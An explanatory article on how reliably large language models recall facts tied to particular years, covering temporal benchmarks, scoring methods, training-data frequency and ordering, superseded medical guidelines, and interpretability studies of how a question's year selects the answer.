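# How reliably large language models recall facts about particular years and decades

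## Questions about a particular year, and how answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them many questions about the past, such as what a house cost in 1985 or who governed Brazil in 2018. The answers to these questions depend on the year, which complicates both how a model produces them and how people score them. Most published measurements come from models older than those on sale in December 2026, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested.

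### From training text to an answer

Training begins with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The training program shows the model the start of a passage, and the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its output, so that this token would have received slightly more probability. Then it moves on and does the same again, an immense number of times. In symbols, the model estimates the probability of a whole text as a product,

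p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Language models learn facts during training because facts help them predict text. A model that must continue "Dante was born in" does better if it gives "Florence" a high probability. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested how far this learning depends on the training text by training pairs of small models, one on ordinary text and one on anonymised text. At 1.7 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text got 34.7% right on a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and the one trained on anonymised text got 3.9%.

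A model's weights don't record which page a fact came from. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) also notes that training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. Models are usually trained on the words of an article without its publication date, and the words seldom include a date. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) found a year between 2010 and 2018 in only about 3.9% of the sentences in its news collection. The sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" was true in 2012 and false in 2019, but nothing in its wording shows when it was written.

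In closed-book recall, a model answers from its weights alone, with only the question to go on. Roberts and colleagues compared this to taking a closed-book exam. In open-book answering, the model also has documents that the user pastes in or a search tool finds. In *NanoKnow* (2026), small models of every size tested answered much more accurately when given a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. Bigger models gained proportionally less because they recalled more without the passage.

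People still confuse answers from a model's memory with answers from documents it was given. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, described critics who faulted a historian for trusting a model's memory, though the historian had supplied original documents in every case.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends. Developers publish a stated cutoff, and tests yield a measured cutoff that may differ from it. The date a model gives when asked is its self-reported cutoff, which may match neither.

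### Facts that carry a year

The idea of consulting a model's weights like a reference work goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). For their test, LAMA, they wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), turned the triple into a sentence with a gap, and checked whether a model ranked the right word first. The best model, Google's BERT-large, filled 32.3% of the gaps correctly on the largest set, about 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata.

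LAMA and its successors store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with no place for a date, so they accept any answer that was ever true, as Dhingra and colleagues pointed out. Roberts and colleagues found the same problem among answers that automatic marking had rejected. Of the 150 they reviewed, 17 were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them, such as who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland is.

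Dhingra and colleagues therefore added the year to each question. They took facts with a start or end date after 2010 from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, picked nine relations whose objects change often, such as sports team, employer, political party and head of government, and wrote a separate fill-in question for every year in which a fact held. The resulting dataset, TempLAMA, has 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020. For example, the right completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

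A time-indexed fact holds only for a stated time and is written as a subject, relation, object and year. The year in the question, called the anchor year, determines which object is correct. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and traces two routes by which the year affects a model's answer. Databases store such facts more compactly, as a row with a start and an end. For example, one row listing Obama as US president from 2009 to 2017 gives the answer for every year in between. The end years can have more than one correct answer, since the US had two presidents in 2017. TempLAMA accepts either answer in such cases, while Niwa and colleagues excluded every year with more than one.

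According to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), the right answer to 70.69% of TempLAMA's questions is the subject's most frequent answer. A model that ignored the year and always gave that answer, such as the club a footballer played for longest, would still get about 70% of the questions right. The dataset also starts in 2010, so scores on it are little evidence of how well a model recalls facts about the 1950s.

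### Four kinds of question

Questions about a past year come in at least four kinds, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

1. The value in year X: what did a first-class stamp cost in 1985?
2. The date of event Y: in what year did the Berlin Wall fall?
3. What was known in year X: what did doctors in 1975 know about the causes of stomach ulcers?
4. How a person of year X would have put it: how would a doctor in 1975 have explained an ulcer to a patient?

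Stamp prices are easy to check, but economic statistics are harder because agencies publish a figure and later correct it. "Growth in 2008" can therefore mean either the number as originally published (the first print) or the number after corrections (the revised value).

Other questions give the event and ask for the year. A model that does well when given the year may not do well on these. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large named the right birthplace for 16.1% of people and the right birth date for 1.4%. Always giving the most common date in the test would have scored 1.9%. BERT-large is much smaller than current models, so these figures don't indicate how accurate current models are, but they show that a model can recall one kind of fact about people much more reliably than another.

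The two ulcer questions are similar but need different answers. A good answer about what doctors knew may use hindsight, and can say that they blamed stress and stomach acid and had not yet identified the bacterium behind many ulcers. A doctor speaking in 1975 could not mention that bacterium. If an answer in that doctor's voice mentions it, or if knowledge of it influences the explanation, the answer shows hindsight leakage, which means that knowledge of later events has shaped an answer that should come from an earlier date. One remedy is a period-trained model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date.

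### Marking the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Marking free-text answers takes judgement, and Roberts and colleagues found that automatic marking had understated what a model could recall. Of the 150 rejected answers they checked by hand, 20 were right but worded differently, and another 20 were right but missing from the answer key.

Plain accuracy can also overstate a model's recall when the date matters as well as the name. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, checked the dates in a model's explanation as well as the answer. One model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave a false date for the start of his reign. Across their experiments, on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and several open ones, right answers with wrong dates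 made up 21.7% on average.

Multiple-choice questions do away with disputes over wording, but they let in luck. The chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn on average: 25% with four options, 50% with two. To remove it, suppose that a model knows some share of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = known share + (1 − known share) × chance,

and solving for the known share gives the correction for guessing:

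known share = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

If a hypothetical model scores 55% on four-option questions, its known share is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40, or 40%. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 40 and guesses at the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a total of 55. Examiners have long used the same correction in another form. They divide the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options, then subtract the result from the number of right answers, which here gives 55 − 45/3 = 40. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces that version to 1924. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction question by question because its questions differ in their number of options.

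The correction for guessing assumes that a model picks at random among all the options whenever it does not know the answer. The psychometrician Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the equivalent assumption about human examinees "usually totally implausible". People rule options out, and Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. That person should expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of the zero that the formula ought to give.

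The distortion could be much larger for questions about years. Suppose the four options are prime ministers and two of them belong to the wrong century. A model that can tell the centuries apart is guessing between two names, so its chance level is 50%, and the same 55% accuracy corresponds to a known share of 10%. False information has the opposite effect. A model that reliably picks last year's office-holder scores below chance on those questions, so the correction understates its recall on the other questions. The corrected figure is therefore a rough guide, but it is better than raw accuracy for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

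The correction also doesn't turn a multiple-choice score into a free-recall score. Frary warned against reading it that way, since people can recognise answers they couldn't have produced. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history tests for language models and reports that performance collapses from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, although the tests also differed in other ways.

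Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is correct much more often than the others. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues asked models whether a feature, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a past society. "Present" was correct 47% of the time, so a program that always answered "present" would have 47% accuracy without knowing any history. They instead reported balanced accuracy, which is calculated by finding the percentage of questions answered correctly for each of the four possible answers, then averaging the four percentages. The program that always answered "present" would get 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 25%. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the widely used software library scikit-learn, defines the measure the same way.

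The models' ranking depends on the measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy for seven models, with Llama-3.1-70B first at 53.2% and GPT-4-Turbo second at 53.0%. In balanced accuracy, GPT-4-Turbo was first at 46.0% and Llama-3.1-70B was third at 40.8%. The correction for guessing lowers GPT-4-Turbo's 46.0% to 28.0%.

Accuracy also counts an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I do not know", the same as a wrong answer. A specific, fluent and false answer given as fact is a confabulation, which many papers call a hallucination. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and the first answers the remaining 40 wrongly while the second abstains on them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, which encourages guessing, since a guess might earn a point and an abstention can't. Negative marking removes the incentive to guess blindly. It deducts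 a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so blind guessing gains nothing on average, and the two models score about 46.7 and 60. Right-minus-wrong scoring, which *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* lists among the most common methods, deducts a full point for each wrong answer, so the models score 20 and 60. The right penalty depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which varies with the user.

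Models differ a good deal in how often they abstain when given the option. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models multiple-choice tests under several marking schemes. The stronger GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. Even so, the ranking under negative marking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy.

Prices and growth rates need a different measure, one that reflects how far each answer is from the true value. The usual choice is root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the answers and the true values. Squaring makes large errors count for more. If one model misses the inflation rate by 2 percentage points in each of three years, and another is exact twice and misses by 6 points once, the average miss is 2 points for both, but the root mean squared errors are 2 and about 3.5. The error is in the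 same unit as the data, so comparisons between decades can be misleading. An error of two dollars is negligible for a house price in 2020 but huge for the price of a loaf of bread in 1930. Abstentions are usually left out because they contain no number to score, so a model that answers only for the easy years can look more accurate than one that answers for every year.

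## How dated facts enter a model and get displaced

A model rarely retains a fact permanently after seeing it in a single sentence of training text. Later training on other text can weaken it, so a fact that appears often is much more likely to last. Facts about a past year are also harder to learn because the text may not show which year it describes, and it usually contains other versions of the same fact from other years.

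### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, got 25% of trivia questions right when about 10 such documents existed and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

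Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web collection, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there. This is good evidence that repeating a fact in the training text causes better recall, although the models are old.

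Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted mentions more precisely. They trained models of up to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia and labelled its mentions of people, places and organisations, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concerned rare facts. For very frequent facts, the model was more often right when the text named both subject and answer instead of using "he" or "the 47th president".

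Neither count depends on the year. A document that mentions Cristiano Ronaldo and Real Madrid counts equally whether it describes 2012 or is a retrospective written in 2019. For a dated fact, the useful count is smaller because it includes only documents that also connect the answer with the right year. A product's 1985 price may therefore be rare in the training text even if the product is famous.

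### Rival versions of a fact

When the training text gives several answers and no dates, the answers compete for probability. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, work through the mathematics. If a model can't tell which year a sentence describes, it predicts the text best when its probability for each answer equals that answer's share of the sentences:

p(answer | fact) = sentences giving that answer / all sentences stating the fact.

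If the training data has 900 undated sentences that place Ronaldo at Real Madrid and 100 that place him at Juventus, the probabilities that fit it best are 90% and 10%. A chatbot that always outputs the most probable answer will name Real Madrid every time, although its weights also hold Juventus.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) produced this kind of split deliberately by fine-tuning four small models, or training them further on a smaller set of texts, to give two conflicting answers to the same questions. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for an answer with no conflicting alternative. Qwen3, a newer model with 4 billion weights, gave each answer 0.37, compared with 0.60. In GPT-2 XL, each answer stayed among the two most probable in almost nine runs out of ten, so neither had erased the other. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path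 Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) notes that a model trained on conflicting text may give the most frequent answer or choose at random among answers of similar probability. A model can split probability in the same way between the first published value of a statistic and its revised value.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found what looks like the same competition in a full-size model. They asked 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables without specifying a date. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model whose training text ran to September 2022, gave answers that best matched 2019.

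The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA2 on questions paired with the answers for one chosen year. Tuning to 2022 raised its F1 score, a measure of word overlap, from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100 against the 2022 answers. Tuning to 2010 raised the 2010 score to as much as 2.8 times its original level. The tuning and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model is unlikely to have learned the test answers during tuning. Tuning on answers from randomly chosen years didn't move the model towards recent answers. LLaMA2 had evidently stored many answers that it didn't normally give. Competition between answers from different years can't fully explain the low scores, though, because they stayed low even after tuning.

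### Dates and the order of training

A year in the text helps only if the model learns to use it. Zhao and Zhu measure how much the year helps as

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y),

where I is the person and attribute in question, V is the answer, Y is the year, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half of the records about someone name employer A, all before 2010, and half name employer B, all after. Without the year the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. With the year there is none, so R is 1 and using the year improves the model's predictions. During a long run of records that all name A, R is 0, and a model can predict well while ignoring the year.

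They tested this on invented biographies of 25,000 people. Each person changed employer about ten times and had 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024, each opening with a phrase such as "In 2010". They trained small models on the same records, either in date order or shuffled. In date order, consecutive records about a person agreed about 99% of the time, and R was at most 0.01 bits. After shuffling, they agreed about 20% of the time, and R was 0.69 bits. The date-ordered model was accurate about the years it had just been trained on but quickly lost the earlier ones, and this recurred on each of five passes through the records. The shuffled model did well on every year, even during the first pass.

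Models trained on records in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new or corrected fact. Shuffling the older records and keeping the most recent years in order gave both good recall of the past and faster updates.

Dhingra and colleagues had earlier found that dating the training text also lets a model learn new facts without losing old ones. An ordinary model trained further on new text alone loses old facts because it cannot tell new text from old. Their model, trained on dated text, learned the new text in about a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch.

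Web text is much messier than these records. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model with 6 billion weights on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order. They compared it with a similar model trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They tested both models on 7,167 subject-relation pairs, mostly about sports and awards, with the year inserted into each question. The model trained in date order had more up-to-date knowledge and matched facts to years more precisely.

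The shuffled model did best on older years, possibly because the crawls repeat older facts more often. Its relative performance across years was nearly the same after 315 billion tokens as after 2.5 trillion, so training on more of the same mixture didn't shift it towards recent facts. Fabre and colleagues report a similar lag in newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, so the pattern isn't unique to LLaMA2.

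Training in date order made the year almost useless to the model in the invented biographies, but not here. One likely reason is that a crawl made in 2024 still contains pages written years earlier, so old and new versions of a fact keep appearing close together. The comparison is also imperfect, because the two models were trained on crawls from different years.

### Superseded medical guidelines

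Clinical guidelines are well suited to studying rival versions of a fact, since professional societies publish recommendations and later replace them. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used them to build a test called TempoMed-Bench. They assembled 3,411 series of guidelines, each from one organisation on one topic, from 23,195 candidate papers in the PubMed Central archive. Language models then picked out recommendations that had changed, checked them, and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. The five options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong ones and "I do not know".

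One question used by Guan and colleagues describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks how to diagnose her under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. That guideline requires a second measure of body fat besides BMI, such as waist size, and then an assessment of the harm to health. The right answer is that she has clinical obesity. To test older knowledge, they changed the year in the question to 2022 and nothing else. The 2022 guideline defined adult obesity as a BMI of 25 or more, so the right answer to that version is that she is not obese.

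On current guidelines, GPT-4.1 scored 71.1% and GPT-5 scored 70.7%. The other 12 models scored between about 45% and 60%, with GPT-4o near the bottom because it abstained on 37% of the questions. The models were 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded guidelines as on current ones. GPT-5, for example, got 37.7% of the historical questions right and 79.7% of the current ones, a ratio of 47%. The 79.7% comes from a separate comparison with search tools. In the main results, Guan and colleagues classed 8.9% of GPT-5's replies as invalid, which may explain its lower score of 70.7%.

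Changing only the year also makes the historical questions harder for reasons that have little to do with memory, which may explain part of the drop. The question writer built each case around a change in the guidelines and asked about the newer version. For example, the Korean woman's waist size, diabetes and liver scan all support the 2024 diagnosis, and a model has to set them aside to reach the 2022 answer.

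Another test used the same pairs of older and newer recommendations. For every year from 2000 to 2026, models had to say whether they agreed with each recommendation, according to the latest guideline at that date. Ideally, a model would switch its agreement from the older to the newer recommendation in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the pairs, and for 78.2% its answers fitted none of the orderly patterns that Guan and colleagues had defined. GPT-4.1's answers fitted none of these patterns for 63.6% of the pairs, and for another 21.8% it agreed with the newer recommendation in every year. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, agreed with both recommendations in every year for 52.7% of the pairs.

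These results probably exaggerate the disorder. Each pair required 54 answers, so a single stray answer could spoil an otherwise orderly pattern. The ideal pattern also requires models to agree with the older recommendation as far back as 2000, even if that guideline did not yet exist, so a model that correctly disagreed for those early years would not match it. The sample also seems small, since the percentages are consistent with only 55 pairs.

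Among current guidelines, accuracy fell gradually from older to newer ones, with no sharp drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which fits the evidence on frequency. But a model can't recall a guideline published after its training text ends, so some right answers probably came from medical reasoning. The instructions for writing the questions required that a knowledgeable reader be able to infer the answer from the case before seeing the options.

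Search tools had a small and mixed effect when Guan and colleagues gave two models access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search the medical literature.

| Model | Search tool | Accuracy on current guidelines | Accuracy on superseded guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | none | 79.7% | 37.7% |
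| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

At best, GPT-5 answered only about half of the historical questions correctly. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the search found the right guideline along with other documents, but the model still chose the wrong answer, which they attribute to conflicts between the documents. The models on sale in December 2026 are newer than GPT-5 and may search better.

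### Never learned, outcompeted or erased

Guan and colleagues suggest that the low scores on superseded guidelines may reflect forgetting during training. The scores could also mean that the model never learned the older recommendation, or that it stored both versions and gave the newer one. TempoMed-Bench tests only finished models, so it can't show whether later training erased a recommendation or the model never learned it.

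There is slight evidence that older and newer recommendations compete in the model. GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation 15% of the time when the question named the newer guideline, and 38% of the time when only the year changed. It may sometimes have guessed which option sounded older, but the simplest explanation is that it had stored some of the older recommendations and the year prompted it to recall them. The wrong answers to the historical questions would be more informative, because a model that had stored both versions should mostly err by choosing the newer one, but the published results for those questions give only accuracy.

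To observe forgetting, researchers have to test a model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that placed single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model. The checkpoints showed that the trace of a document jumped after the model trained on it and then mostly faded. Yet at the end of training, documents placed early were about as detectable as those placed much later. The experiment tested for traces of text rather than answers to questions, but it means that equal scores for early and late material in a finished model are not evidence against forgetting.

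In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), facts inserted into the training of the smaller OLMo-1B faded at broadly similar rates whether they were added after about 500 billion tokens or after 1.5 trillion. Gottesman and colleagues tracked facts that occurred naturally in their training text and tested their largest model every 20,000 steps. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared ten times or fewer. It also forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times, so frequent repetition doesn't guarantee that a model will keep a fact.

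A model that stops giving the right answer may still know it but rank it second. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked OLMo-7B over 40 checkpoints and found the reverse during learning. The correct name was among the likely candidates fairly early in training, and the model then had to learn to rank it first. Studies of forgetting should therefore record how far an old answer falls in the ranking.

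Training after the main stage can also displace facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trained a model on both old and new versions of a set of facts, then applied preference tuning, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. The standard method suppressed facts the model had just learned and left its overall score lower than before tuning. A modified method raised accuracy on old facts from 78.2% to 95.4% when questions named the period. The tuning material also included the old facts, so this gain shows that training can teach a model to give the answer for the right period, but not that older memories survived unchanged.

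Erasure seems the least likely of the three explanations for the guideline results. Developers usually shuffle the main training text, so old and new guidelines are mixed together and forgetting should affect both. Forgetting would affect superseded guidelines more if a later stage of training concentrated on recent text, but TempoMed-Bench offers no evidence of that. Rarity and competition don't depend on such a stage. If competition is the cause, though, it is puzzling that LLaMA2 tended to give answers that were several years old, whereas the models in TempoMed-Bench did better on the newer guidelines. Cases written around the newer guideline may account for some of the difference.

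Researchers could investigate this with the OLMo models, whose developers release the training text and many checkpoints. Guan and colleagues included one of them, OLMo-3-7B, in their test. Researchers could count the documents that state each version of a recommendation, then ask about both versions at every checkpoint and record where each ranks. If the older version never ranks high, the model never learned it. If it stays just behind the newer version, competition is the better explanation. There would be good evidence of erasure only if the older version once ranked high and later fell far down the list.

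## How the year in a question selects the answer

A model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid", and if the year is changed to 2020, it should answer "Juventus". The two prompts differ only in the year, so researchers can trace how that difference spreads through the network and changes the answer.

### The standard account of recall

A model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adds two updates to every vector:

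new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update.

Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector, which here is the vector of "for". Only attention moves information between tokens, so it has to carry the effect of the year to "for", directly or through other words.

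In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave what has become the standard account of how models recall facts with a single answer, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple". They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector of its last token, here "Music". Attention then brings the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt. In higher layers, attention heads copy the fact that fits the relation from "Music" to the prompt's last token.

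Much of the evidence comes from attention knockout, which blocks attention between two parts of the prompt over a band of layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the last token's access to the other words in earlier layers cut the probability by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer in only about 70% of predictions, so the account doesn't fit every case.

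When a fact has several answers, the subject and relation are not enough to select one. Ronaldo's vector could hold both clubs, and both fit "played for", so the year must somehow favour one of them.

### Temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to the year. They treated the model as a network of connected components, estimated how much cutting each connection would reduce the model's score for the right answer, and kept the connections that mattered most. They did this for dated facts from 1999, 2004 and 2009, such as footballers' clubs, presidents, chief executives and defence budgets, and for undated facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh and the number of sides of a shape. A few attention heads, which they named temporal heads, mattered for almost all the dated facts and none of the undated ones.

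They then disabled these heads. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, relative to the other candidates, before and after.

| Model | Temporal heads | Dated facts | Undated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | layer 15, head 0; layer 18, head 3 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B chat | layer 17, head 15 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | layer 10, head 13 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

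Recall fell only for the dated facts, and most of the drops were small. Phi-3-mini had the largest, but nearly all of it came from defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, its average would have fallen only from 29.1% to 28.4%. In Llama-2, the biggest drop was for each country's highest-grossing film, from 23.1% to 9.4%, while the probability for athletes' teams fell only from 41.9% to 40.0%. The temporal heads therefore explain little of how a model answers the question about Ronaldo.

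These heads seem to carry information about time, not just about numbers. They still played a part, though a weaker one, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Park and colleagues also took a head's output from prompts that Llama-2 answered confidently and added it to a prompt where the model had confused the same year. In one case this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev. Of all the model's heads, the one in layer 18 corrected the most answers.

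MLPs respond to years too. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) replaced the MLPs of three small models with transcoders, which imitate an MLP but split its work into many features that are easier to interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that were active for every year tested, and about 40 more for each individual year. Some features responded to the events of a period, such as the coronavirus pandemic, rather than to the digits of a date.

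Inverting the 31 general features cut Gemma 2's F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, whereas inverting 31 random features cut it to 0.74. When Govindan and colleagues amplified the features for 2020 in questions that named no year, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.18, still well below the 0.35 it reached when the question stated the year. The features appear to be necessary for using a date, but they don't select the answer by themselves.

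### Two routes from the year to the answer

Niwa and colleagues traced the whole path from the year to the answer in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took questions from TempLAMA and kept a subject and relation only if the model correctly gave different answers for at least two years. Every prompt began with five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years.

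They started with attention knockout, blocking one part of the prompt from the year across nine neighbouring layers at a time. The effect is

Δp(ℓ) = p_blocked(c; ℓ) − p_normal(c),

where c is the first token of the right answer and ℓ is the middle layer of the nine. If blocking lowered the probability of "Real" from 0.8 to 0.3, for example, Δp would be −0.5.

Blocking the subject's attention to the year did the most damage in the early and middle layers, while blocking the last token's attention to the year did damage from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation ("played") had little effect. The order was the same in all four models, so the year seems to reach the answer by two routes. In the subject route, attention copies the year into the vector of "Ronaldo", and the last token later draws on that vector. In the direct route, attention copies the year to the last token.

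#### The route through the subject

Knockout shows where a model depends on the year, but not what the year changes there. To find that out, Niwa and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. In the Ronaldo example, this means running the 2020 prompt but replacing the vector of "Ronaldo" at one layer with the one from the 2010 prompt. The prompt still contains 2020, so any shift towards Real Madrid must come from the replaced vector.

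Patching produced this shift, raising the score of the answer for the first year and lowering that of the answer for the second, most strongly in the middle layers. If the subject also had answers for other years, their scores hardly changed. Besides storing facts from all periods, the subject's vector therefore already favours the answer for the year in the prompt.

Perhaps the year simply adds the same "2010" signal to every subject. If so, it should be possible to turn one vector into the other by adding a fixed shift τ:

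vector(Ronaldo, 2010) ≈ vector(Ronaldo, 2020) + τ.

Niwa and colleagues estimated τ by averaging the difference between the two years over other subjects. They then tested the shifted vector and the true 2010 vector while blocking every other path from the year. To score the result, take the gap between the scores of the two answers, here Real Madrid minus Juventus:

recovery = (gap after the change − gap before it) / (gap with 2010 − gap with 2020).

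If the gap is normally +4 with 2010 and −4 with 2020, a change that moves it by 3 has a recovery of 3/8, or about 38%. At the layer where the two vectors' effects differed most, the true vector recovered 24% to 38%, depending on the model, and the shifted vector recovered −1% to 10%. A generic year signal thus reproduced 21% of the true vector's effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen, 26% in Ministral and none in DeepSeek.

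Most of the effect therefore depends on the subject as well as the year, as if the vector stood for "Ronaldo in 2010". But the estimate of τ was an average over all kinds of subject, so the test doesn't show whether the signal is specific to Ronaldo or shared by footballers.

The relation then influences which attention heads copy from the subject's vector. Niwa and colleagues picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation and removed what they copied from it. The model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random. Doing the same to the heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the year changed the top answer in only 2% to 5% of prompts. This fits the idea that the year has already shaped the subject's vector before these heads copy from it. It doesn't contradict the work on temporal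 heads, which attend to the year itself.

#### The direct route

To isolate the direct route, Niwa and colleagues took only the information that attention had copied from the year to the last token in one run and inserted it into the other run. In the Ronaldo example, the vector for the last token, "for", would receive the signal from "2010", while everything else would come from the 2020 prompt. This transfer recovered 37% to 49% of the gap between the two answers.

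They then repeated the test while fixing the last token's MLP updates at their original values, and the effect fell to at most 1%. The signal that arrives at "for" evidently doesn't favour either club yet. MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one of them.

#### How the routes combine

Each route carries only part of the year's effect. Niwa and colleagues measured each one's share by allowing only the subject, only the last token, both or neither to receive information from the year, and recording the right answer's lead over an answer from another year. In three models, the gains from the two single routes added up to within 5% of the gain from both together. In DeepSeek, they added up to 7% less. Together, the routes supplied 69% to 90% of the year's normal effect, and the rest depended on other words receiving information from the year.

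Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the questions that at least one of them helped. That count includes tiny gains, and under stricter thresholds the share was 42% to 66%. Weakening the subject route did not make the direct route stronger, so the direct route isn't a backup for it.

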